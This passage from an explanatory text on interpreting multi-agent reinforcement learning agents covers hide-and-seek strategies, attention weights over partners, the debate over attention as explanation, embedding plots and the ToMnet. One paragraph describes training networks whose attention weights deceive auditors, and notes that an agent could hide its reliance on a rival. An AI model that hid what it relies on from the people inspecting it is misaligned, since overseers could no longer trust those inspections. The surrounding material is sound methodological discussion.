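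A clear difference shows that the cook is sensitive to the partner it had. Since the current observation is the same in both cases, the partner's influence reaches the action through memory. The difference doesn't show what the memory contains, because the rate of onions, the soups served and the cook's own plans also differ between the two histories.

A third history can help narrow this down. In it, the partner is idle and the conveyor belt delivers onions at the fast partner's rate. If the cook behaves differently after this history than after one with a fast partner, the delivery rate can't be the whole explanation, although the cook might be responding to the sight of the belt.

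A distance near zero is also hard to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen a moment when every sensible cook would do the same thing, such as taking a burning pot off the stove.

### OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a study done largely at OpenAI, describes the best-known strategies that researchers have identified by watching agents. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a simulated area with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents can move objects and lock them in place. At each step, the hiders earn +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers earn the opposite. For the first 40% of each episode, the seekers can't move and nobody earns anything. Agents get no reward for using objects.

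Baker and colleagues describe six stages:

1. The seekers chase and the hiders run away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters.
4. Some 10 million episodes later, the hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, the seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb on top of it and "surf" it to the shelter.
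6. The hiders lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

The researchers supported these descriptions by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and counting how many the agents locked, averaged over three training runs. For example, once the hiders had learned to build shelters, they moved and locked more boxes before the seekers' release. The researchers also noted that these measurements do not show where an object went or why.

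The hiders lock away the ramps while the seekers still can't move, before anything in the episode can show whether these seekers use ramps. This looks like a response to what the seekers are about to do, but a fixed habit learned over millions of episodes against ramp-using seekers would look the same. One could test for such a habit by pairing the hiders with seekers from an earlier checkpoint that have not yet discovered ramps, and checking whether the hiders stop locking the ramps away after the seekers have had a chance to show what they can do.

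The evidence for teamwork also has another possible explanation. Baker and colleagues report that teams of two and three hiders locked 25% and 36% more boxes, respectively, than a single hider, and they describe this as division of labour. But larger teams would probably also lock more boxes if each hider simply went to the nearest unlocked box, without representing its teammates' plans.

To measure what the agents had learned, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks. They compared these agents with agents trained on each task from scratch and agents first rewarded for exploring states they had rarely visited.

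| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many of six boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both |
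| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slower learning |

The shelter result is the most surprising because the hide-and-seek agents had spent millions of episodes building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect the agents' skills were too entangled to carry over easily.

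They also tested agents from each of the six stages. Performance on "lock and return" rose steadily, and last-stage agents did 20% better than first-stage agents. But on the two building tasks, first-stage agents, which had not yet learned to use any tools, did about as well as later ones, and on object counting they did best of all. The test results therefore only partly matched the progress visible in the videos.

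None of these five tests measures whether an agent represents other agents, because each involves a single agent and the researchers filled the inputs about other players with zeros. The study is good evidence that competition can produce complicated strategies, but it does not show whether any agent keeps track of what another agent intends, knows or can do.

### Behaviour nobody thought to measure

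Baker and colleagues probably would not have found box surfing with measurements chosen in advance. They had expected the locked ramps to be the final stage, and a count of box movements rose only slightly when the seekers began to surf. In a variant where the hiders had to protect food, the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes, which would have been recorded as a failure if the researchers had been counting forts around the food.

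A pattern found by watching episodes still needs testing on a wider set. Gao and colleagues did this with a programming agent. In one failed run, their automated coding tool picked out a sequence in which the agent noted that it should test its changes, recognised that it couldn't, and submitted them anyway. They then looked for this pattern in 32 runs and found it in four of the 16 failures and one of the 16 successes.

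The gap is in the direction expected from the first run, but if the two groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. At the observed rates, a study would need roughly 60 runs of each kind to have a good chance of confirming the difference.

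## Reading attention weights over other agents

A researcher watching trajectories has to infer which partner an agent was responding to. With attention, the network computes a weight for every partner at every step, which the researcher can plot. Reading the plot correctly requires knowing how the network computes the weights and what it does with them, even though the plot seems to make inference unnecessary.

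### From query and key to weight

Suppose the cook now shares its kitchen with three partners. The network encodes its information about each partner j as an embedding e_j, and its information about the cook as e_c. A learned matrix W_q then turns e_c into a query vector, and two other learned matrices, W_k and W_v, turn each e_j into a key vector and a value vector. A query works roughly like a search term, a key like the label on a folder, and a value like the folder's contents.

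The network scores each partner by how well its key matches the query:

s_j = (W_q e_c) · (W_k e_j) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by its square root stops the scores from growing with the size of the vectors, which would hamper learning. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

α_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

If the three scores are 1.95, 0.69 and 0, their exponentials are 7.03, 1.99 and 1.00. Dividing each by the total of 10.02 gives weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The head outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors, x = Σ_j α_j v_j.

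Because the weights sum to 1, each one depends on every partner's score. If the first partner leaves the kitchen, the second partner's weight rises from 0.20 to 0.67, even though its score is still 0.69. Someone who plotted only the second partner's weight might conclude that the cook had become more interested in that partner.

### Why a large weight can make a small contribution

How much a partner contributes also depends on the length of its value vector. For example, a partner with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. A partner with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4, which is five times as long, but an attention map would make the first partner look four times as important.

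Plotting α_j multiplied by the length of v_j corrects this error, but other gaps remain between a weight and its effect on behaviour.

A large contribution from the head makes no difference to the cook's actions if later layers don't respond to changes in that direction. If the network has several attention layers, the vector for each partner already contains information about the others when it reaches the second layer. A high weight on partner A in that layer may therefore bring in information about partner B.

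Information can also bypass attention. Many networks have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the cook's own observation includes its partners' positions, the network can react to a partner whose attention weight is close to zero.

Most networks have several attention heads, and a map that averages them can be misleading. If one head puts 0.9 of its weight on partner A and another puts 0.9 on partner B, the average shows moderate weight on both. Heads also differ in how much they affect the network's output, which can't be read from the weights alone. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that finding out what a network uses requires an intervention, such as removing a head and measuring how much worse the network performs.

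Finally, a head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when none of the inputs are useful. The head can put most of the weight on an input with a very short value vector, so that the input adds little to the head's output. A weight of 0.8 on a vector of length 0.1 could be an example of this.

### The Actor-Attention-Critic study

*Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019) describes one of the best-known uses of attention over other agents. The method trains actor networks, which are the agents' policies, and critic networks, which estimate how much reward will follow from an action. The learning algorithm uses these estimates to improve the actors.

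The attention is in the critic, which receives every agent's observation and action during training and uses four attention heads to weigh the other agents. The actor receives only its own agent's observation, and after training the agents act without the critic. The weights therefore show whose observations and actions the critic uses to predict an agent's reward, but not what information the agent uses when it acts.

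Iqbal and Sha used three tasks:

- In Cooperative Treasure Collection, six hunters pick up coloured treasure and take it to one of two banks, depending on its colour. Everyone earns a shared reward when a hunter deposits treasure.
- In Rover-Tower, four rovers that can't see their surroundings have to reach their destinations. At the start of each episode, the environment randomly pairs each rover with one of four towers. The tower can see the rover and its destination, and guides it with one of five possible messages. Each pair loses reward according to the rover's distance from its destination.
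- Cooperative Navigation is an existing benchmark task with shared rewards.

To test whether the critic needed to be selective, they also trained a version with all attention weights fixed and equal, at 1/7 each for seven other agents. They trained each version with six random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and other random parts of training. In Cooperative Navigation, the average reward was −1.74 with learned attention and −1.76 with uniform attention (both ±0.05). Uniform attention was also competitive in treasure collection, but it did poorly in Rover-Tower.

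Iqbal and Sha attribute the difference to the rewards. In the two tasks with shared rewards, an agent's own observation is enough for a decent prediction, and no particular partner matters much. In Rover-Tower, a rover's reward depends on what one specific tower can see. So even if the learned weights in treasure collection formed a striking pattern, a critic whose weights had no pattern would have done about as well.

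Iqbal and Sha also measured the entropy of the weights, which shows how evenly a head spreads them:

H = −Σ_j α_j ln α_j

For attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230, or about 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An even split between three partners gives the maximum of ln 3, about 1.10, and putting all the weight on one partner gives 0. An entropy of 0.80 is equivalent to an even split between about 2.2 partners (e^0.80).

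With seven other agents, the maximum entropy of a head's attention weights is ln 7, about 1.95. Iqbal and Sha plotted each head's entropy during training. In Rover-Tower, each rover appeared to use a different combination of the four heads, while in treasure collection the agents used the heads in similar ways. Iqbal and Sha consider this difference unsurprising, since rovers have individual rewards and treasure collectors share theirs.

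Low entropy shows that a head is selective but not which agent it attends to, since weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) have the same entropy. To find out which agent the critic attended to, Iqbal and Sha paired one rover with different towers and plotted the weights. Most of the weight went to whichever tower was the rover's partner, while the weights on the other rovers stayed near zero. A critic that always put the most weight on the same tower would not have produced this pattern.

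Together with the poor result for uniform attention, this is good evidence that the critic learned to draw on the right tower. But it may be using the tower only as a source of coordinates, since the tower's observation contains the rover's position and destination, which the critic needs to predict the rover's reward. Similarly, the cook might track the onions and not the partner who brings them.

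### Three published readings

Iqbal and Sha could check their reading because they knew which tower belonged to which rover. *Attention-based Fault-tolerant Approach for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2019) allows a similar check. In its version of Cooperative Navigation, only some agents, called "gifted", see the landmarks' true positions, and the others receive inaccurate ones. A critic that can tell good information from bad should therefore give the gifted agents more weight. Geng and colleagues report this result in scenes with five agents, of which between one and four were gifted.

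However, these maps come from a version of the task in which the same agents stay gifted throughout training, so a critic that had learned to favour agent 1 regardless of its observations would produce the same map. Each map also shows only the heads the agent appeared to use most, which could make the pattern look cleaner than it is.

Another version of their task could settle the question. In it, the gifted agent is whichever one is closest to the centre, so it can change during an episode, and the attention weight should move to the new gifted agent. Geng and colleagues plotted the entropy of the attention weights for this version. It starts at 0.69, or ln 2, the maximum with two other agents, but entropy can't show whether the favoured agent was the gifted one.

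In *AIIR-MIX*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2023) concluded that high attention weights indicate cooperation. They trained teams to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their method gives each agent an extra reward during training, and the attention is in the network that computes this reward. They plotted the weights for one battle in which each side had two units called Stalkers and three called Zealots. The Zealots always gave more weight to each other than to the Stalkers. Li and colleagues also matched two increases in weight to moments when Zealots seemed to be working together.

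The way the network computes the weights suggests a simpler explanation. It turns each agent's state and last action into an embedding, takes the cosine similarity of each pair of embeddings, and applies softmax. Two Zealots that stand close together and do the same thing will probably have similar embeddings, and therefore high weights, whether or not either takes the other into account. The formula also limits how much the weights can differ. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so no weight can be more than e², or about 7.4, times another.

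Li and colleagues assume that agents working as a team have very similar observations and actions, but the same battle contains a likely counterexample. A badly damaged Zealot stops fighting and flees just as another Zealot starts to attack. This could well be good teamwork, even though their actions are opposite.

Their experiments compared win rates on four maps over five training runs, and on two of the maps also tested versions with parts of the method replaced, including the attention. These comparisons are evidence about whether the method helps teams win, but not about whether a high weight marks cooperation. To test that, a researcher could ask blinded coders to label cooperating pairs in a few hundred battles, then check whether those pairs have higher weights than unlabelled pairs that are equally close together and doing the same thing.

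Motokawa and Sugawara (2023), in *Interpretability for Conditional Coordinated Behavior in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put attention in the network that chooses the actions, so the objection about critics doesn't apply. Eight agents of four types collect objects on a 25-by-25 grid. Each agent sees the 7-by-7 area around it, and the network, called DA6, also receives information such as the agent's position on the whole grid. Agents earn rewards only for certain objects in certain regions:

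| Agent type | Upper right | Lower left |
|---|---|---|
| B | Collects triangles | Collects triangles |
| C | Collects triangles and stars | Earns nothing |
| D | Earns nothing | Collects triangles and stars |

Motokawa and Sugawara set up a scene with a type B agent, a near triangle, a far triangle, and a type C agent close to the near triangle. In the upper right, B gave C a weight of 0.128 and headed for the far triangle. In the lower left, B gave C a weight of 0.106 and headed for the near triangle. They conclude that B understands when C is pursuing the same target and gives way to avoid competition.

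The change in behaviour is informative because B's local view was the same in both scenes. But B's position on the grid changed, and B may have learned to keep away from any other agent in the upper right. The difference in weight is also small, and one pair of scenes can't show whether it is typical.

Type D agents allow a better test, because they compete with B in the lower left but not in the upper right. If B recognises competitors, it should give way to C in the upper right and to D in the lower left, and its attention weights should follow the same pattern. If B has only learned a rule about regions, it should treat C and D alike in each region. The test works only if B can observe each agent's type.

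In a second pair of scenes, B's weight on C doubled from 0.062 to 0.124 when Motokawa and Sugawara added seven objects to the right, beyond B's view. They read this as attention to a competitor for those objects. However, C was also on the right. In scenes without C, adding the seven objects raised the weight on an ordinary object on the right from 0.130 to 0.179, so B may have given more weight to everything in the direction it was about to move. Motokawa and Sugawara acknowledge that they showed the agents' explainability only qualitatively, in several situations.

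### Testing an impression about enemies in Amidar

None of these studies measured how often the apparent pattern held. Atrey and colleagues did so for a claim about the maze game Amidar, though the claim was based on object saliency maps, which are made by masking objects, rather than on attention. Enemies near the player tended to look more salient in the maps, so Atrey and colleagues hypothesized that the agent avoided collisions because it had learned to identify nearby enemies.

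They first recorded 1,000 frames of one episode. For each of the five enemies, they calculated the correlation between its saliency and its distance from the player, counted in horizontal plus vertical steps. If nearby enemies are more salient, the correlation should be clearly negative. They then moved salient enemies closer to or further from the player and measured saliency again.

| Enemy | Observed correlation | p-value | Correlation after moving the enemy | p-value |
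|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | 0.26 | −0.001 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.35 | 0.039 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.00016 | −0.022 | 0.79 |
| 4 | −0.275 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | −0.028 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.13 | −0.063 | 0.47 |

Correlations between an enemy's distance and its saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12. Two were statistically significant, but the one for enemy 3 has the wrong sign, because that enemy was slightly more salient when further away. For enemy 4, distance accounts for only about 8% of the variation in saliency. The p-values are probably too low, since neighbouring frames of one episode are nearly identical and aren't independent observations.

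The correlation given for enemy 2, −0.298, looks like a misprint. Over 1,000 frames, it would have a p-value near zero, but the reported p-value is 0.35, which is about right for a correlation of −0.030.

After the intervention, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, and none was significant. The p-values imply roughly 110 to 150 measurements for each of enemies 2 to 5. That was probably enough to detect a correlation as strong as the one observed for enemy 4, so that correlation probably came from something other than distance.

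Atrey and colleagues report no correlation for other types of saliency map either, but the figures in their appendix are less clear. With perturbation saliency, which blurs part of the image, all five observed correlations were negative and highly significant, between −0.19 and −0.32. After they moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was significant. For these maps, the viewers' impression may have described the episode correctly, although distance was mostly not the cause.

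In a second Amidar experiment, Atrey and colleagues manipulated the displayed score, for example by setting it to random numbers or counting it down from 3,000. The score's saliency changed over time in almost the same way in each case, but the agent's reward fell by different amounts. A saliency map can therefore stay much the same while the behaviour it is supposed to explain changes.

These results don't show that attention weights would fail the same tests, but the tests are easy to apply to them. A researcher who thinks an agent attends to nearby rivals can record weights and distances over many episodes, then move the rivals and check whether the weights change.

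### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers in natural language processing have debated since 2019 whether attention weights explain a network's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that for many texts, they could replace a trained classifier's attention weights with very different ones and leave its prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if a network would make the same prediction while attending to other words, the original weights are not the only plausible explanation for that prediction.

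This is possible because different weights can produce the same weighted sum. If two words have identical value vectors, for example, shifting weight from one to the other has no effect. A text with dozens of words allows many such shifts, while a cook with three partners allows fewer. If no partner's value vector is a weighted combination of the other two, with weights summing to 1, every change in the attention weights changes the sum. That change may still not affect the output of later layers, so the objection is weaker for a small group of agents but still applies.

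Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the existence of one explanation doesn't rule out others. They confirmed that alternative weights exist for some classification tasks, but found that these worked less well than the original weights in a simpler diagnostic network. They concluded that the trained weights had captured something real about how words relate to the prediction. In their view, whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which reflects what the network uses.

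*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) objects that a trained network never produces the weights that Jain and Wallace found, so nobody would have relied on them as explanations. More worryingly, its own experiments changed the training itself to keep attention away from certain words, which produced networks whose actual weights could mislead an auditor. The same method could presumably train an agent that relies on a rival while giving that rival a low weight.

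Later work suggests that the type of task matters. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) cites evidence that a network classifying single texts can perform just as well without its learned attention weights. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that a method for training networks with alternative weights worked for classification, but not for answering questions or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Iqbal and Sha similarly found that uniform attention was good enough for some tasks but not for Rover-Tower.

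Work from 2026 has not ended the dispute, but it emphasises interventions more. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) moves the question from classifiers to models that generate text, using GPT-2 and three larger models. Its experiments redistribute 16% to 24% of the attention, confirm that the weights have shifted, and then check whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction. Without that confirmation, unchanged behaviour could mean that the intervention had failed to move the weights.

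*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions for a faithful explanation. The importance scores must predict the effects of interventions, and the interventions must be of a kind that occurred in training. The second condition matters for agents because a cook that has always had three partners may behave strangely with two simply because the situation is new. Its behaviour would then be weak evidence of how much it relied on the missing partner.

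### Attention as a bottleneck

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) argue that attention built into an agent is better evidence than a saliency map made afterwards. Their Atari agent divides its view of the screen into a grid of 27 by 20 locations. Four attention heads each condense the whole grid into one vector, and the part of the network that chooses actions receives these vectors but not the grid. Attention is therefore a bottleneck for all visual information. With a saliency map, researchers have to infer what an agent uses from how it reacts to blurred or masked images.

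Mott and colleagues supported this argument with several tests. In one, they inserted an extra fish into the image of the diving game Seaquest, at a time and place where fish never appear. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it and fired. Because the fish was only a picture, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. This shows that the agent could respond to something new rather than just repeat a memorised sequence.

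They also set every weight below a tenth of the highest weight to zero and rescaled the rest. In four games, the agent performed no worse, so it apparently didn't need information from the areas that look dark on the map. A saliency map made by blurring the image largely matched the attention map. The agent's median score across the games was 407% of human level, compared with 285% for the better of two agents without attention.

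This is good evidence that the dark areas of the map didn't matter much, but it doesn't show that every bright area did, because the researchers didn't remove the high weights. The layers before attention also combine each location with its neighbours and with previous frames, so the vector for an enemy's location may include its direction of movement or a nearby wall as well as what is visible there. Mott and colleagues themselves say that the maps are not necessarily a complete account.

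The argument also depends on information about other agents reaching the critic only through attention. In treasure collection, every agent sees the others' positions directly, and the critic receives that observation without passing it through attention. The critic therefore needs attention to learn what the other agents observe and do, but not where they are.

### Checks on an attention claim

The most direct check is to mask the partner with the highest weight and see whether the agent's action probabilities change. The researcher should also mask the other partners, one at a time, in the same states. If masking the partner with the highest weight shifts the probabilities by an average total variation distance of 0.21, and masking the one with the lowest weight shifts them by 0.03, the weights give a reasonable idea of which partners affect the agent's actions. If masking the partner with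 the lowest weight shifts them by 0.19 instead, the weights are a poor guide, because the two partners have nearly the same effect.

The result depends on how the researcher masks a partner. Setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others can more than triple the second partner's weight, as happened when the first partner left the kitchen, so the test amplifies one partner while removing another. Replacing the partner's value vector with its average over many episodes leaves the weights unchanged, but the average may not resemble any real partner. Designers who plan to use masking can hide random partners during training so that the agent has experience with hidden partners.

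Swapping partners avoids some of these problems because the agent still meets a complete set of realistic partners. If the cook gives most weight to the fast partner, the researcher can exchange the fast and slow partners' places in the network's input. If the weight follows the fast partner, it depends on something about that partner, but if it stays with the first place in the list, the network favours that place regardless of who occupies it. The researcher should also exchange the partners' positions in the kitchen, in case the cook gives more weight to whoever stands nearest to the stove.

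Training a new agent with equal attention weights, as Iqbal and Sha did, shows whether the task requires selective attention. To test whether an already trained agent relies on the weights it learned, researchers can replace them with equal ones. That agent may then do badly even if a new agent trained with equal weights does well, because the new agent can learn another way to do the task.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one shows how much of the attention pattern comes from the network's design. The researcher feeds the same recorded episodes to a copy with random starting weights and plots its attention. In the method from Li and colleagues, an untrained network might well have higher attention weights between Zealots, since similar inputs tend to produce similar embeddings even before training. Only the difference between the trained and untrained patterns can be due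 to training.

The researcher should then repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds. Ten thousand frames from one agent give precise information about that agent, but the agent is only one example of what the training method produces. The researcher can't match heads by number across runs, because head 1 in one run may function like head 3 in another. It is better to calculate one figure per run, such as how often the partner with the highest total weight is also the one whose masking changes behaviour most, and compare it with the same figure for an untrained network. If training made no difference and each run were equally likely to score higher or lower than its untrained counterpart, all six of six runs would score higher only about 1.6% of the time. At least five of six would do so about 11% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance.

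## Plotting embeddings and checking the clusters

An attention map has one number for each partner, and each number has a known formula. The numbers in a hidden state have no such labels, so researchers often plot whole vectors as dots and look for clusters. They have to choose which vector to plot, which time steps to take it from, a projection method and a colour scheme, and any of these choices can create or hide a cluster.

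### Choosing the vector, the steps and the colours

The choice of vector limits what the plot can support. The cook's full hidden state includes its position and the state of the pots as well as anything about the partner, so the partner may account for only a small part of the plot's structure. A vector from the last layer before the action largely reflects what the cook is about to do, so its clusters may correspond to the cook's plans. If the network has a built-in partner module, that module's output is more specific to the partner, but the designers trained it to carry that information.

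The researcher then decides whether a dot stands for one time step or a whole episode. With one dot per step, forty episodes of 600 steps give 24,000 dots. Neighbouring steps are almost identical, so the dots from one episode tend to form a clump or a thread, and forty clumps can appear even if the hidden state contains no information about the partner. Averaging over each episode leaves forty dots, which is closer to the number of independent observations.

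An average over the whole episode includes the first steps, when the cook hasn't yet seen any of its partner's behavior. Averaging over only the last minute avoids this, but by then the kitchens with fast partners have served more soups. The matched-state test reduces both problems because the researcher can take the hidden state at a moment when the cook has seen plenty of its partner's behavior and the two kitchens look the same.

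The usual projection methods, PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, normally place the dots without using the partner's type, and the researcher colours them afterwards. A careful paper shows the same layout several times, coloured by partner speed, time step, soup count and position. If soup count separates the dots as well as partner speed does, the plot can't show which of them the hidden state reflects. Trying properties until one matches the clusters has the same flaw as watching 300 episodes to find a striking one.

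### PCA, t-SNE and UMAP

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, and then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most. A vector's positions along these two directions are its coordinates in the plot.

A PCA plot can bring points closer together but can't push them apart, so a gap between two groups in the plot is also a gap between the original vectors. However, groups that are far apart in the original space may overlap in the plot. If the cook's position accounts for 60% of the variation and the partner's speed for 3%, the plot will mostly show where the cook stood. Researchers should therefore report how much of the variation the two plotted directions capture, and look at later directions too.

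t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, aims to keep neighbours together and gives up on preserving all distances. For each vector i, it turns the distances to the other vectors into neighbour probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between vectors i and j, and σ_i sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. If σ_i is 1 and the other vectors are at distances 1, 2 and 3, the exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

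Users choose a perplexity instead of setting σ_i directly. Perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbours, and equals 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. The three probabilities above have an entropy of 0.79 bits and a perplexity of about 1.7. If the user chooses a perplexity of 30, t-SNE adjusts σ_i for each vector until its probabilities have that perplexity. This makes σ_i smaller in crowded regions than in sparse ones, so the size of a cluster in the plot is weak evidence of how spread out the original vectors are.

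For n vectors, t-SNE then combines the two directions of each pair into P_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. It computes a matching Q_ij for the dots in the plot, proportional to 1 / (1 + r_ij²), where r_ij is the distance between two dots. Finally, it moves the dots to reduce the mismatch:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P_ij log(P_ij / Q_ij)

Neighbours that end up far apart in the plot add a lot to this sum. Pairs that were never neighbours add almost nothing directly, so the sum only loosely constrains the distance between separate groups.

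The dots settle where no small move reduces the mismatch, so their final positions depend on where they started. *LambdaLens* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a version of t-SNE that takes graphs as input. With random starting positions, layouts of the same graph differed between random seeds by roughly 17–27% of their radius, even after the researchers rotated them to match. For the same reason, a reader can't directly compare the positions of dots in plots from different checkpoints.

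Wang and colleagues also point out that changing the perplexity changes the neighbour probabilities before t-SNE moves any points. If a cluster splits at a new perplexity, the plot may therefore reflect different neighbourhoods, not just a new arrangement of the same ones.

UMAP, which Mon-Williams and colleagues used for their Overcooked agents, works in a broadly similar way. It links each vector to its nearest neighbours in a weighted graph, then arranges the dots by pulling strongly linked ones together and pushing others apart. Its main setting is the number of neighbours.

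*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller et al., 2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that researchers often misread such plots. One well-known mistake is to treat the distance between two clusters as a measure of their similarity. If a t-SNE plot places medium-speed partners beside fast ones and far from slow ones, it doesn't follow that the cook treats medium partners more like fast ones than slow ones.

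### The ToMnet

The best-known plots of agents modelling agents come from the ToMnet, a network that Rabinowitz and colleagues trained to observe agents in small grid mazes and predict what they would do. It doesn't act in the mazes itself. A character network turns each of an agent's past episodes into a vector and adds these vectors to form the character embedding. A mental-state network turns the current episode so far into another vector. A prediction network receives both vectors and the current map, and predicts, among other things, the agent's next action and the object it will end up taking. The ToMnet's input includes the whole maze and every action, but not the agent's rewards, policy or identity.

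The simplest agents moved at random, each choosing among five actions with its own fixed probabilities. In populations with the parameter α = 0.01, most agents nearly always repeated one action, while in populations with α = 3 they mixed their actions. The ToMnet received up to ten past actions and predicted the next one.

In this task, Bayes' rule gives the best possible prediction. If an agent has taken an action n times in N observations, the probability that it will take that action next is (n + α) / (N + 5α). After a single move to the left, the probability of another left move is 0.96 (1.01 / 1.05) when α is 0.01, but 0.25 (4 / 16) when α is 3, which is barely above the 0.20 for an unobserved agent. The ToMnet's predictions closely followed the formula for the population it had trained on.

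Rabinowitz and colleagues restricted the character embedding to two numbers so they could plot it without projection. The points spread in different directions depending on how often the agent had taken each action. The formula for good predictions uses only these counts, so the plot matches what a good predictor should contain. The embedding is only a tally of actions, even though the network is called a theory of mind.

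In the next population, each agent planned the best route to whichever of four objects it valued most. The two-dimensional embeddings of 100 agents now grouped by preferred object, with the embeddings of agents that the ToMnet had not yet observed in the middle.

The third population consisted of agents with neural networks of their own, which earned the most by visiting a subgoal before taking their preferred object. They came in three types:

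- Blind agents saw nothing of the maze but had a memory.
- Memoryless agents saw the 5-by-5 area around them.
- The remaining agents had both sight and memory.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 120 agents for the ToMnet to learn from, one for each combination of three types, four preferred objects and ten random seeds. They trained another 120, with new seeds, to test it.

A two-dimensional character embedding was no longer enough to train the ToMnet well. With eight dimensions, the researchers could find hardly any structure in the embeddings. Clear clusters appeared after they penalized the amount of information in the embedding. Two of the eight dimensions separated the three types of agent, two more separated the preferred objects, and the other four carried no information.

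The plot also showed, unexpectedly, that the memoryless agents formed two clusters. Rabinowitz and colleagues compared the ToMnet's predictions at the centres of the clusters and found that one group explored anticlockwise and the other clockwise. The agents had learned the two classic ways of following a wall, keeping it on the left or on the right.

These plots are much stronger evidence than they would be without independent checks. The researchers had built the agents, so they knew each one's type and preferred object without looking at the clusters. The test agents came from separate training runs, so the ToMnet could not have memorised them. Its predictions could also be scored without anyone judging the plots by eye, and they were best when the prediction network received both the character embedding and the mental-state embedding.

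The blind agents served as a control. They can't show a preference for an object they can't see, so their embeddings should not separate by preferred object, and they didn't.

The study also shows that the absence of clusters means little. The version with eight numbers had no visible structure, although Rabinowitz and colleagues needed that version for the task. Clusters emerged when they changed the training, so the plots show that a ToMnet can organise its embeddings neatly when its training pushes it to compress them, but not that a network trained only to predict would do so.

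### The ToMnet's false-belief test

To test whether the ToMnet allowed for false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues changed the maze so that when an agent stepped on the subgoal, there was a 10% chance that the other four objects would instantly swap places. An agent with a 5-by-5 view noticed the swap only if it happened within two squares. Otherwise, it kept heading to where it had last seen its preferred object.

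The test was a version of the Sally-Anne story. The researchers forced an agent along a path on which it saw its preferred object and then moved away from it to reach the subgoal, at which point a swap might happen. The agent became far less likely to turn back if it could see the swap, but its behaviour didn't change if it couldn't. The ToMnet correctly predicted that agents wouldn't respond to swaps they couldn't see, even though its own input included every swap.

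In a broader test using randomly generated mazes, the ToMnet predicted the overall pattern correctly, but its predictions did not change sharply at the edge of the agent's view. It somewhat overestimated the effect of distant swaps on agents. Surprisingly, a ToMnet trained without any swaps produced much the same pattern.

The network could produce that last result without keeping any record of what the agent believes. If it has learned that distant objects rarely affect an agent's next step, it will also predict that distant swaps rarely do. But a single rule about distance is not enough, because another ToMnet adjusted its predictions to agents with different fields of view, which it had to infer from their past behaviour. The evidence supports the claim that the ToMnet's embeddings reflect how far an agent can see, but it is less clear whether they also contain something like the agent's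 outdated map.

Rabinowitz and colleagues later trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained a ToMnet to predict these reports. It learned to predict them even when they were wrong. Training it required access to the agents' reported beliefs, which the researchers say is unlikely to scale to the real world. The ToMnet also never had to act among the agents it observed, and the researchers left that step to future work.

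### Policy embeddings judged by later tasks

Grover, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems*, tested whether embeddings of other agents were useful to an agent that had to act. Their network turns each observation and action in an episode into a vector and averages these to get one embedding per episode. They trained it in three ways:

- For imitation, a second network uses the embedding of one episode to predict the same agent's actions in another episode.
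- For identification, the loss falls when two episodes of the same agent have closer embeddings than episodes of different agents.
- The combined version uses both.

One environment was RoboSumo, a wrestling game for simulated four-legged robots. The other was ParticleWorld, where a speaker sends messages to guide a listener to a landmark. The ParticleWorld embeddings describe listeners.

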